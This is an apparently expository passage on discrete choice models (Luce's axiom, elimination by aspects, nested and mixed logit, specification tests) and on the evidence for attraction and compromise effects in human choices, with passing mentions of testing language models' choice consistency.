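The first row is a limit, because if the colours had no weight, the commuter would have no aspect to use in choosing between the buses and the procedure would never end. Kohli and Jedidi assume that all options are distinct and let the weights of the distinguishing aspects shrink equally towards zero, which has the same effect as tossing a coin between the buses.

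Elimination by aspects predicts a sharper choice between near-copies than the product rule does. If the weight of "red" rises to 2, while "bus" stays at 9 and "blue" at 1, the red bus is chosen over the car 11/21 of the time, or 52%, and the blue bus is still chosen over the car 50% of the time. The product rule combines these two figures to predict that the red bus is chosen over the blue one 52% of the time. Elimination by aspects predicts 67%, because the shared aspect drops out and the choice depends only on the colours, weighted 2 to 1. In Tversky's example, Paris with a bonus has every aspect of plain Paris and one more, so it is always chosen.

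Elimination by aspects satisfies regularity, as all random utility models do. Kohli and Jedidi prove that the procedure gives the same probabilities if the chooser ranks all the aspects at random in advance and then works down the list. The ranking can be the order in which the logit model's alarm clocks ring, with one clock for each aspect and a rate equal to its weight. Any fixed list of aspects puts all the options in a fixed order, and the chooser takes the highest one on the menu. The theory is therefore a random utility model, as Tversky had already shown.

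Under this theory, constant odds and the product rule hold only in special cases, such as when the options have no aspects in common and the theory reduces to the logit model. The more popular of two options can also fall behind the other when more options are added. With a weight of 3 for "bus", 2 for "train" and almost none for colour, the procedure gives the percentages in the example of the train and the three buses.

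This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Three options can have six kinds of aspect that matter, one unique to each option and one shared by each pair. Only the ratios of the six weights count, so an analyst can adjust five numbers, and the data contain just five independent numbers, three from the pairs and two from the menu of three. The theory still rules out some results, such as violations of regularity, but a good fit to three options is weak evidence for it. With ten options there are 1,022 possible kinds of aspect, one for each group of options that could share something the rest lack. Kohli and Jedidi note that the theory has had little practical use, and suggest this is because it lacked an account of its random errors and seemed remote from utility maximisation.

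Tversky compared the theory with experimental choices. According to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*, it better predicted choices among gambles and among college applicants, but not choices in a simple task with dots. This is plausibly because gambles and applicants have more separate features on which a chooser can eliminate them than patterns of dots do.

### Adding an exact copy

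An exact copy makes a cleaner test because it has no aspects of its own with weights to estimate. The test starts with a menu of A and B, then adds B', a copy of B. Two possible measures are the log-odds of A against B alone and the log-odds of A against B and B' together.

Under Luce's axiom, B and its copy B' have the same weight. Adding B' leaves the odds of A against B at v(A)/v(B), so the log odds don't change. The odds of A against B and B' combined are v(A)/(2v(B)), half the original odds of A against B alone, which lowers the log odds by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

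Under elimination by aspects, A keeps its choice probability, and B and B' each get half of what B had. The odds of A against B double, a shift of +ln 2, while the odds of A against the two copies together stay the same. For a model that picks a parrot over a bicycle 70% of the time, a second, identical bicycle gives these results:

| | Parrot | Each bicycle | Log-odds, parrot against one bicycle | Log-odds, parrot against all bicycles |
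| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bicycle | 70% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two bicycles, Luce | 54% | 23% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Two bicycles, elimination by aspects | 70% | 15% | 1.54 | 0.85 |

If the copies get equal shares, the two shifts differ by ln 2, so either one determines the other. A result halfway between the theories would have shifts of +0.35 and −0.35. If B' gets r times the share of B, the difference is ln(1 + r), and a researcher needs both measures to describe the result.

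A shift of +ln 2 in the log-odds of A against B would refute Luce's axiom, but it wouldn't show that the chooser eliminates options aspect by aspect. Thurstone's model predicts the same shift if the noise of the two copies is perfectly correlated. The nested logit, a later model that groups similar options, also predicts it in its limiting case.

Exact copies are also awkward to offer, since a list with the same item twice looks like a mistake. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* runs the test on a model and uses a paraphrase of B, called B', instead of a copy. But a paraphrase may be more or less attractive than the original. If B' has half the weight of B, Luce's axiom predicts a shift of −0.41 nats against the pair instead of −0.69, so a researcher should first test B and B' separately against A.

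## Nested logit and other models of similar options, 1978 to 2000

*Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden, 1978) used the choice of a home to develop the nested logit, a model that keeps most of the convenience of the logit formula but allows for options that are nearly copies of each other. The analyst first sorts the options into groups, called nests. In McFadden's example, each community is a nest of dwellings that share many features the analyst never measures, such as the character of the streets.

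### From nests to choice probabilities

Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, which falls as the options in the nest become closer substitutes. McFadden wrote it as 1 − σ. The choice probabilities take three steps:

1. Inside a nest, divide every utility by λ and apply the logit formula. Option i's share of its nest is e^(u(i)/λ) / S, where S is the sum of e^(u(j)/λ) over the nest's options on the menu.
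2. Compute the nest's inclusive value, I = ln S.
3. Apply the logit formula to the nests, giving each one the utility λI. The nest's choice probability is e^(λI) divided by the sum of the same expression over all nests.

Option i's choice probability is its share of the nest times the nest's probability. Apart from a constant, λI is the average utility of whichever option in the nest turns out best, so it rises when the nest gains an option. If a nest has only one option, I is u/λ, so λI is u.

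If the commuter's car, red bus and blue bus all have utility 0 and the buses share a nest, then S = 2 and I = ln 2 for that nest. In the third step, the bus nest has weight e^(λ ln 2) = 2^λ and the car has weight 1, so the probability of taking either bus is 2^λ / (2^λ + 1).

| λ | Both buses | Each bus | Car | Log-odds, car against one bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
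| 0.5 | 59% | 29% | 41% | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 54% | 27% | 46% | 0.52 |
| almost 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 |

At λ = 1 the model is the plain logit, and as λ falls to 0 the model approaches the common-sense answer. Adding an exact copy of one bus shifts the log-odds of the car against that bus by (1 − λ) ln 2, so the copy test gives a direct estimate of λ. A shift of 0.35 nats, halfway between the predictions of Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects, means λ is 0.5.

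With n identical buses, the nest's weight is n^λ. If there were nine colours of bus and λ were 0.5, 25% of commuters would drive, compared with 10% under Luce's axiom. McFadden describes a study by Lerman that applied the same idea to neighbourhoods in Washington, D.C. The study added λ times the logarithm of the number of dwellings to each neighbourhood's utility, so a neighbourhood's weight increased with its size, but less than proportionally.

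Analysts can estimate the model in two rounds with ordinary logit software. The first round uses only choices within nests and gives the utilities divided by λ. The second uses choices between nests, with the inclusive value as an explanatory variable whose coefficient is the estimate of λ. Estimating both levels together uses the data more efficiently.

### Where constant odds survive

Dividing the probabilities of two options in the same nest cancels everything except their own utilities:

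P(i) / P(j) = e^((u(i) − u(j))/λ)

No third option appears in this ratio, so the odds between two buses stay the same whether the menu also holds a car, a train or a third bus. Across nests they can change. For the red bus and the car, which is alone in its nest,

P(red) / P(car) = e^(u(red)/λ − u(car)) × S^(λ − 1)

where S now covers the buses on the menu. If λ is below 1, the exponent λ − 1 is negative, and every added bus increases S and lowers the odds of the red bus against the car. A train in a nest of its own doesn't enter S, so adding it leaves these odds alone. The nested logit therefore relaxes Luce's axiom only for options that join the nest of one of the two under comparison.

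The grouping therefore matters, but options can't always be divided into separate groups by similarity. In Gul and colleagues' example, the large airline overlaps with each of two small airlines that have nothing in common with each other. McFadden's paper also contains a more general formula in which one option can belong to several groups, each with its own λ.

### The noise behind the formula

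The nested logit is a random utility model. Each option's noise still has a Gumbel distribution when considered alone, but two options in the same nest share some of it. Their joint distribution is

P(ε(1) ≤ x and ε(2) ≤ y) = exp(−(e^(−x/λ) + e^(−y/λ))^λ)

At λ = 1 this becomes the product of two Gumbel distributions, so the noise terms are independent. McFadden, citing earlier work, gives their correlation for any λ as 1 − λ, but it is 1 − λ². The difference between the two noise terms has variance π²λ²/3, whereas it would be π²/3 if they were independent. The ratio of the first variance to the second is λ², and this ratio equals 1 minus the correlation. At λ = 0.5 the correlation is 0.75.

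McFadden shows that keeping every λ between 0 and 1 is sufficient for the model to be a random utility model. The formula still produces percentages when λ is larger, but they can be strange. For example, if λ = 2 and a commuter picks the car 90% of the time and the red bus 10%, adding an identical blue bus raises the red bus's share to 15%. This can't happen in a random utility model, so a fitted λ well above 1 is a warning that the nests, or the whole approach, may be wrong.

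### Two options from one nest

On a menu of two options from the same nest, the choice of nest is trivial and only the first step remains:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(i) − u(j))/λ))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the utility gap divided by λ. If the two options come from different nests, each is alone in its nest and the gap is not divided. Suppose the red bus and the car have equal utility, and the blue bus has a utility 0.41 nats higher. The commuter picks the blue bus over the car 60% of the time, whatever λ is, but picks it over the red bus 69% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 84% at λ = 0.25. The product rule would require 60% against the red bus too, because the commuter is equally likely to pick the car or the red bus when choosing between them.

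Tversky and Russo's results with rectangles fit this pattern. Dividing the log-odds for dissimilar shapes by those for similar ones gives a λ of 0.71/1.73, or 0.41, for the similar pair. The implied noise correlation is 0.83, close to the 0.82 needed if the noise is normal.

An analyst who sees only choices between near-copies can't separate the utility gap from λ. A choice rate of 69% could come from a gap of 0.81 nats with λ = 1 or from half that gap with λ = 0.5. To distinguish these cases, the analyst also needs comparisons with options outside the nest. Bakshi and colleagues use the two-option formula for votes between related chatbots and note that such votes can't test the nested logit's predictions for larger menus.

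### Normal noise with correlations

Probit models extend Thurstone's approach to larger menus by giving all the options jointly normal noise. The analyst doesn't need to define nests, because every pair of options can have its own correlation. If the two buses have correlation ρ, the car's noise is independent, and all three means and standard deviations are equal, the car's share is

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

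This is 1/3 when ρ = 0 and 1/2 when ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.75 it is 42.0%, and the nested logit with the same correlation gives 41.4%, so in this example the choice between normal and Gumbel noise hardly matters.

Probit has no such simple formula for most larger menus, so the computer has to evaluate an integral with one dimension fewer than the number of options. In *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, Hausman and McFadden (1981) attributed the limited use of probit to these integrals. Simulation has since made them manageable.

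The other difficulty is that pairwise choices provide too little information. Ten options have 45 correlations and nine utility gaps to estimate, even if every option's noise has the same spread, but a complete set of pairwise questions yields only 45 percentages. Bakshi and colleagues therefore warn that pairwise data can't identify the full pattern of correlations, however many answers a researcher collects. The researcher has to use larger menus or outside information about which options are alike.

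### Mixed logit

When some options are near-copies, a population's combined choices can also violate Luce's axiom even if every person obeys it. Suppose half of all commuters give the car a weight of 9 and each bus a weight of 1, and the other half give the car a weight of 1 and each bus a weight of 9.

| | Car, when the rival is the red bus | Car, when both buses run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car lovers | 90% | 82% |
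| Bus lovers | 10% | 5% |
| All commuters | 50% | 44% |

The odds of car against red bus stay at 9 to 1 in one group and 1 to 9 in the other. But in the whole population they rise from even to 1.54 to 1, because the blue bus takes more trips from the red bus than from the car.

The same mixture also makes choices between near-copies look more one-sided. If everyone gives the blue bus 1.5 times the weight of the red one, 60% pick the blue bus over the red one. Only 54% pick it over the car, even though the population still splits evenly between the car and the red bus.

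The mixed logit formalises this idea by averaging the logit formula over a distribution of tastes:

P(i from C) = average over α of [ e^(x(i)·α) / (sum of e^(x(j)·α) over the menu) ]

Here x(i) lists the attributes of option i, and α lists how much a particular chooser cares about each one. When there are a few types of chooser, as in the table, the model is also called a latent class model. One could also average over different prompts to one language model, so pooled answers can violate the axiom even if the language model satisfies it under each prompt.

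McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that this model is extremely flexible. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- A vector z of observed attributes describes each option, and a vector s describes each chooser. Both come from compact sets, which for such vectors means closed and bounded.
- Menus have at most some fixed number of options, all of them distinct in their observed attributes, and the set of possible menus is compact.
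- The chooser maximises a bounded, continuous function of z, s and two kinds of random term, one attached to the option and one to the chooser. These terms have uniform distributions and vary continuously with z and s.
- Ties have probability zero.

Then for any small positive number η, there is a mixed logit whose choice probabilities differ from the true ones by at most η, for every chooser description s and every possible menu. The attributes x in this mixed logit are a finite list of continuous functions of z and s.

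The proof replaces the true utility function with a polynomial whose coefficients are random, then adds scaled-down Gumbel noise. The noise makes each choice follow a logit model, and the random coefficients supply the rest of the variation. The options must be distinct, which excludes buses that the analyst can't tell apart, though a brand name counts as a distinguishing attribute.

Train (2012), in *Mixed Logit*, summarizes the result by saying that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model. This summary can easily be misread, because the theorem lets the analyst add as many attributes as necessary, such as squares and products of the original ones. McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how many terms a given problem requires, and that the data may not determine the resulting parameters.

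Applied studies often use only the few attributes they have, which can be restrictive when the same options appear on many menus. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for a fixed set of options, mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across menus only if, roughly speaking, the number of attributes is at least the number of options minus one. In the paper's example of DVD sales, with four products and two attributes, the usual specification can't closely approximate half of the possible preference rankings. No taste distribution makes products 1 and 3 close substitutes, so a retailer using the model could drop the wrong DVD.

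### Refit on a smaller menu

Hausman and McFadden's test, published in *Econometrica* in 1984, can help an analyst judge whether the plain logit is good enough before adopting a more complicated model. If the odds between options are constant, an analyst can estimate the same coefficients from part of a menu as from the whole menu, and the test relies on this.

The analyst first fits the logit model to all the choices. Next, the analyst removes one or more options, discards everyone who chose them, and refits the model to the remaining people as if the smaller menu had been the whole menu. If the model is right, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

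T = (b_small − b_full)′ [V_small − V_full]⁻¹ (b_small − b_full)

where b holds the coefficients that both fits can estimate, and V is the matrix of their estimated variances and covariances. Under the logit model, T follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, usually with one degree of freedom per shared coefficient.

Hausman and McFadden tried the test on 1975 data from 1,408 American households, each of which had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. Dropping the households without a dryer left 961. When the model was refitted to these, the coefficient on operating cost nearly tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036, while the coefficient on purchase cost stayed at −0.016. The implied annual discount rate on future operating costs fell from about 120% to about 40%. The test statistic T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, above the 1% threshold of 16.8.

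A rejection like this doesn't prove that similarity between the dryers caused it. Hausman and McFadden stressed that the test also rejects if the analyst has chosen the wrong explanatory variables. They then fitted a nested logit with both dryers in one nest and got λ = 0.36, with a standard error of 0.12, which supports the idea that households see the two types as close substitutes.

But when they deliberately put the gas dryer in a nest with having no dryer, the estimate of λ was 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03. The evidence against λ = 1 was even stronger for this implausible grouping, though it fitted the data far worse. A λ below 1 is therefore weak evidence that the nests are correct.

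The test performed well in Hausman and McFadden's own calculations. In a simple example with three options and 1,000 choices, it wrongly rejected a true logit model 5.0% of the time at the 5% level. Tests of this type performed worse in later simulations by Fry and Harris and by Cheng and Long, which Seshadri and Ugander (2020) describe in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*. They often rejected data from true logit models, even with very large samples, and often passed data from other models. Hahn, Hausman and Lustig (2020), in *Specification test on mixed logit models*, extended the approach to check whether a mixed logit is adequate.

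### How many answers a test needs

According to Seshadri and Ugander, Luce had already roughly estimated in 1959 that a test of his axiom might need thousands of choices. The test would compare the odds between two options on a menu of two with the odds between them on a menu of three.

With N answers from each menu and equally popular options, the standard error of the change in log-odds is √(10/N). For the standard error to be half the size of the shift, each menu needs about 4,000 answers for a shift of 0.1 nats, 330 for 0.35 and 80 for 0.69. Reading a language model's token probabilities directly avoids this sampling error for any one prompt.

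Testing the axiom in general is much harder, because a violation could be confined to any one menu. Seshadri and Ugander prove that, in the worst case, the number of choices any test needs grows at least in proportion to √d, after an adjustment for how the menus overlap. Here d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus the test covers.

If the test covers every possible menu drawn from n options, d is about n × 2^(n−1), so the requirement grows exponentially. Adding ten options multiplies it by roughly 30. A researcher with 20 options would also have to offer more than a million menus, since no test can detect a violation on a menu that nobody has offered.

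Testing is more manageable if it covers only pairs, because the lower bound on the number of answers then grows in proportion to the number of options. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) shows that practical tests can match this rate when the researcher compares all pairs. With k answers for each pair of n options, the smallest detectable departure from a model with one utility per option shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the answers per pair halves it. A test for one particular effect, such as that of a near-copy on three chosen options, needs no more than the few hundred or few thousand answers in the calculation above.

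### What no random utility model can do

For a finite set of options without ties, any random utility model amounts to a probability distribution over rankings, from which the chooser draws one on each occasion. Any ranking that makes x the choice from menu C with an extra option d also makes x the choice from C alone. Therefore

P(x from C) − P(x from C with d) = the probability that x beats the rest of C but loses to d

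The model obeys regularity because a probability can't be negative. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) credits the regularity condition to Block and Marschak (1960).

With three options, regularity is all that a random utility model requires. With four or more there are further conditions, and McClellon (2015), in *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*, studies choice rules that satisfy regularity but can violate the others. One of these conditions concerns the probability that x beats y but loses to both z and w:

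P(x from x, y) − P(x from x, y, z) − P(x from x, y, w) + P(x from all four) ≥ 0

If x has a 50% share against y alone and a 30% share when only one of z and w is added, its share must be at least 10% when both are added. Regularity alone would allow a share of zero.

A model can violate regularity only if the menu itself affects how people evaluate or notice the options. McFadden and Train mention one such model, "mother logit", in which each option's utility can depend on all the other options on the menu. Caliari and Petri analyse two other ways regularity can fail, in which people have trouble telling options apart or overlook some of them.

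The nested logit is even less able than other random utility models to account for a helpful decoy. Suppose a shop adds a slightly worse version of one of its two bicycles. If the worse version joins the original's nest, it lowers the original's share and, when λ is below 1, also lowers the original's odds against the other bicycle. In a more general random utility model, the worse version could take all its buyers from the other bicycle, which would improve the original's odds. But the original's share still couldn't rise, so no choice of nests, correlations or taste distributions can reproduce an increase from, say, 50% to 55%.

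## Attraction and compromise effects in people, 1982 to today

In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet refuted. Five years later a team at Duke University refuted it with products that almost nobody wanted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, used menus such as this one, with quality rated out of 100:

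| Six-pack of beer | Price | Quality rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The target dominates the decoy, which costs the same and has a lower rating. The competitor doesn't dominate the decoy, because the competitor costs more. Researchers therefore call the decoy asymmetrically dominated, and they call the resulting rise in the target's share the attraction effect.

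The 153 business students in the experiment chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each with two numerical attributes. On average, the target's share was 9.2 percentage points higher with a decoy than without one. It was higher in 18 of 24 comparisons, and only about 2% of choices went to the decoy.

The effect was smaller when the same people made both choices. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target got 53% of their choices without the decoy and 56% with it. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students repeated their earlier answers.

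### Why random utility models can't explain it

If nobody chooses the decoy, any chance change in the other two options' shares raises one of them, which technically violates regularity. The result is evidence of more than chance because the researchers had predicted which option would gain.

Simonson and Tversky (1992) point out in *Choice in Context* that differences in taste can't explain the gain either, because a group in which everyone takes the option they value most always obeys regularity. The result therefore rules out every random utility model, including the nested logit and elimination by aspects.

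People may infer something about the products from the decoy. To test this, Simonson and Tversky first showed people pictures and descriptions of five microwave ovens from a catalogue. Half then chose between a small Emerson and a larger Panasonic, both at 35% off. The other half could also choose an even larger Panasonic at only 10% off. Adding the third oven raised the share choosing the Panasonic at 35% off from 43% to 60%, even though everyone had already seen all the ovens. With 60 people per menu, the rise was only just significant on a one-sided test.

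Earlier experiments had missed such violations because most of them left out dominated options. An added option that people like takes share from the existing ones. Huber and colleagues argue that this loss can hide a smaller shift towards one of them.

### Options in the middle

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, replicated the attraction effect with 372 students. A $1.90 beer got 31% of choices when paired with a $2.80 beer, 43% when he added a decoy that it dominated, and 19% when the decoy favoured the $2.80 beer instead.

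He also predicted and found the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one. A calculator with 16 functions got 26% of choices when the other two had 24 and 32 functions, and 48% when they had 8 and 24. The calculators with more functions were also more likely to need repair, so none dominated another. Across five product categories, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle.

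Most of these comparisons don't test regularity, because they set one three-option menu against another. A cleaner comparison used options that people could see but not choose. Students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% risk. When the menu also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours and had a 6% risk, 40% did. A random utility model predicts no change, because the students could choose from the same two batteries in both cases.

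The table compares these effects with the similarity effect and with repulsion, a reversed attraction effect that researchers found later.

| Effect | Position of the added option | Result | Conditions it can break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | Close to an existing option and about as good | It takes share mainly from that option | Constant odds |
| Attraction | Close to the target and worse, but not dominated by the competitor | The target gains share | Constant odds and regularity |
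| Compromise | Beyond the target, which becomes the middle option | The target gains on the competitor | Constant odds, and regularity if the target's share exceeds its share of the pair |
| Repulsion | Close to the target and worse, as for attraction | The target loses share to the competitor | Constant odds, and regularity if the competitor's share exceeds its share of the pair |

### Shifting weights

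A decoy might change how much each attribute matters. In the beer menu, quality ranges from 50 to 70 without the decoy and from 40 to 70 with it. If people judge differences relative to the range on offer, the competitor's 20-point lead in quality counts for less with the decoy, because it covers only two thirds of the range instead of all of it. The target's 80-cent price advantage covers the whole price range either way, so adding the decoy makes the target look better by comparison.

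By this logic, a worse decoy should help the target more. A beer rated 30, for example, would shrink the competitor's lead to half the range. But Huber and colleagues found the same gain of 13 points for moderate and extreme decoys of this kind. They also tried a $2.20 beer rated 50, which adds a price between the other two and might draw attention to price. The target gained only 4 points from such decoys, which was not statistically significant.

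Simonson and Tversky propose that people compare rates of exchange instead. They asked people to choose between computers in which an extra kilobyte of memory cost $2. Among those who had previously chosen between computers in which it cost $4, 52% took the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had previously seen a cost of 50 cents. This may be sensible for computers, since earlier prices reveal something about the market, but the researchers found a similar shift in choices between gifts of cash and book coupons, where that justification is weaker. On this account, a decoy makes people more likely to choose the target because the target is a good deal compared with the decoy.

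### Evidence that builds up

Decision field theory treats a choice as a race in which evidence for each option accumulates over time. Attention moves back and forth between the attributes. While it rests on price, each option gains or loses evidence depending on how its price compares with the others. Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend extended the theory to menus of three or more options in 2001. In simplified form, the evidence x(i) for option i changes at each step according to

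new x(i) = s × x(i) − (the sum of c(i,j) × x(j) over the other options j) + v(i)

Here s is slightly below 1, so old evidence fades, and v(i) is option i's current advantage over the average of the others. c(i,j) measures how strongly option j inhibits option i, and is larger when the two are more alike.

The decoy keeps losing to the target, so its evidence becomes negative. If that evidence is −2 and c is 0.1 between decoy and target, the middle term adds 0.2 to the target's evidence at that step. It adds little or nothing to the competitor's evidence, because the competitor is too different from the decoy. The chooser takes the first option whose evidence reaches a threshold.

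The theory can also produce the similarity and compromise effects. But it predicts a stronger attraction effect in people who deliberate for longer, because the target's boost builds up over time. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, review the evidence and conclude that the effect is stronger in quick, intuitive decisions. This counts against the theory, unless people who think for longer also switch to a different way of choosing.

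### Reasons that are easy to give

Simonson suggests that people who can't decide look for a reason they could defend. The target's advantage over the decoy is such a reason because anyone can see it, whereas whether price matters more than quality is debatable. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, similarly argue that people look for dominance because it simplifies the task.

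To test his idea, Simonson told some students that their choices would appear under their names in a booklet for the class to evaluate, and promised the others confidentiality. He compared each option's share when the decoy favoured it with its share when the decoy favoured its rival. The gap was on average 17 points wider among the students who expected their classmates to evaluate their choices. The compromise effect hardly differed between the two groups, although a pilot study had found a difference.

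He also asked 23 graduate students to think aloud. One student, choosing among three supermarkets, had rated distance as far more important than variety and at first picked the nearest. The student then noticed that one of the other two was closer and had more variety than the third, and switched to it. Students mentioned that a decision was difficult more often when they chose the dominating option without first saying that one attribute mattered more. This fits the idea that people use dominance to break ties, though what they say while choosing may not be what causes the choice.

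The compromise effect may have a different cause. Simonson and Tversky propose that an option's disadvantages relative to its rivals count for more than its advantages. Suppose three video recorders score 2, 1 and 0 on quality, and 0, 1 and 2 on cheapness. Compared with its two rivals, the middle recorder has advantages and disadvantages that each total 2, while for each extreme they each total 3. If disadvantages count double, the middle recorder comes out ahead, with −2 against −3 for each extreme.

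A rule that explains the attraction effect may be unable to explain the compromise effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, prove this for a rule that scores options by their rank on each attribute. In a simplified version, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. Suppose price and quality get equal attention, and the target ranks first on price and the competitor first on quality. The two have equal scores until a decoy that is second on price and last on quality is added, which gives the target an average of 1.5 points and the competitor 1. In the compromise case, a middle option ranks second to one of two extremes on each attribute, so it always averages 1. The extremes' averages add up to 2 however attention is divided, so at least one of them is always 1 or more, and the middle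 option can never beat both.

### The dispute over replication

By 2014 many experiments had found attraction effects, but most of them described products with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, objected that people buying a television look at the screens instead of comparing a quality score of 7.3 with one of 8.8. They found the effect in four of five experiments with numerical attributes. In their experiments with pictures, verbal descriptions or direct experience, such as tasting a drink, they found it only twice, and the decoy sometimes reduced the target's share.

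In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn published a larger set of tests, which Kato and colleagues summarise. They found a significant attraction effect in 12% of 91 choice scenarios. The rate was 24% for the 37 scenarios that used only numbers and 4% for the 54 that used words or pictures. These rates may understate how often the effect occurs, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. Even so, a researcher can't assume that a decoy will work in a new menu.

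Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect needs certain conditions, which *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) lists. People must not already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor, must notice that the target dominates the decoy, and must neither want the decoy nor intensely dislike it. The effect can also fail if people differ greatly in how they weigh the attributes. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, had already found that the effect's strength depended on similar factors, including knowledge of the product, involvement in the task and the decoy's similarity to the target.

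These conditions are reasonable, but they make the effect harder to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure to find it on a missing condition. The result hardest for them to explain came from Trendl and colleagues in 2021, who used real films, took care to meet the conditions in the reply, and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

The attraction effect can also occur when people see the options as pictures. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed nearly 1,500 people photographs of two olive oil bottles, the larger of which cost more. Adding a partly filled bottle of the larger size raised the large bottle's share of choices from 42.5% to 69.9%. Adding a partly filled small bottle raised the small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%.

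The result reversed when the options differed in kind rather than quantity. In one experiment, people chose between two logos with different typefaces. Adding a badly spaced version of one logo reduced that logo's share from 55% to 46%. In another, adding a distorted arrow sign reduced the share of the well-drawn sign in the same colours from 40.3% to 31.5%. Fewer than 2% of people chose the flawed versions, so this is repulsion and not the similarity effect. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people see the target and decoy as two examples of one type, so the decoy's flaw also counts against the target.

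A decoy can also fail because it is worse than the competitor as well as the target. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* illustrates this with rectangles. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 8 wide and 5 high. The decoy is wider than the competitor, but people who judge area see that it is smaller than both other rectangles.

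An attraction effect can arise if people compare options in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. If the target beats the decoy, the competitor and decoy tie, and the target and competitor each beat the other half the time, the target has at least as many wins as the competitor. With a coin toss to break ties, people choose the target 75% of the time. If the competitor also beats the decoy, the target's share falls back to 50%. The experiments fit this account. With star-like shapes, the target beat the decoy much more clearly than the competitor did, and there was an attraction effect. Rectangles in the same triangular layout produced none on average.

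### Decoys in shops and on websites

The largest field study, *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. The researchers picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on the wine app Vivino. They checked whether either wine dominated the average of the other wines on offer. When one did, its log-odds of being chosen over the other wine in the pair rose by 0.08 nats if it was the cheaper wine and by 0.04 if it was the better-rated one. From an even split, these are shifts of 2 and 1 percentage points, and the researchers put the overall effect at roughly 1%.

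The effect came mostly from people who seldom bought wine. Frequent buyers were nearly indifferent regardless of which wine had the advantage, perhaps because they relied on their own experience with the wines.

Devine and colleagues didn't know what was on the shelves, so they inferred it from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. This leaves out wines that nobody bought, which would include the purest decoys. They also used an average of several wines as the decoy, which a shopper can't see. Because the analysis covers only purchases of the two wines in each pair, it tests whether the odds between them stay constant but doesn't test regularity.

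Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) found no attraction effect in an experiment on a flight search website, reported in *No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options*. In 146,851 searches, the site recommended the cheapest and the fastest flight. For some users, it also recommended a decoy, a flight that one of these two dominated. About 17% of users selected a flight whether or not they saw the extra recommendation, and the flight that the decoy favoured did no better than its rival. But the decoy was already in the list of results, so the experiment made it more prominent instead of adding a new option.

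Kato and colleagues tested adding decoys on a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed randomly selected artists to suggest adding a plan that cost more than an existing one (the target) but offered nothing extra. Only 4.4% of these artists added one, compared with 0.9% of the others, so the estimates were imprecise. Sales rose significantly only among artists with middling sales, mainly because they gained subscribers. An attraction effect should also move subscribers from the cheaper plan to the target, but the evidence for that was weak.

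### How large the effect is

The studies had different starting shares, so the table gives the change in the log-odds of choosing the target over the competitor. Where the researchers did not report this change, it is calculated from the published shares. The figure for different students in the 1982 experiment assumes that the target and competitor started with equal shares.

| Study | Choices | Shift towards the target (nats) |
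| --- | --- | --- |
| Huber and colleagues | Six product categories, different students | 0.37 |
| Huber and colleagues | The same categories, same students two weeks apart | 0.20 |
| Simonson | Beers and cars | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Simonson and Tversky | Microwave ovens | 1.08 |
| Brendl and colleagues | Pictures of olive oil bottles | 1.09 to 1.14 |
| Brendl and colleagues | Pictures of scarves, logos and arrow signs | −0.40 to −0.36 |
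| Devine and colleagues | Wine purchases | 0.04 to 0.08 |

In a laboratory, a well-designed decoy can double or triple the odds in favour of its target, while the wine data suggest that the odds change by 4% to 8%. Effects as large as doubling or tripling are probably not typical even in laboratories, since so few of Yang and Lynn's scenarios produced a significant effect.

Researchers have found the attraction effect in many settings, including gambles for real money, and in young children, hummingbirds, honeybees and even slime moulds. But its strength in people is not constant, so a single number cannot represent it.

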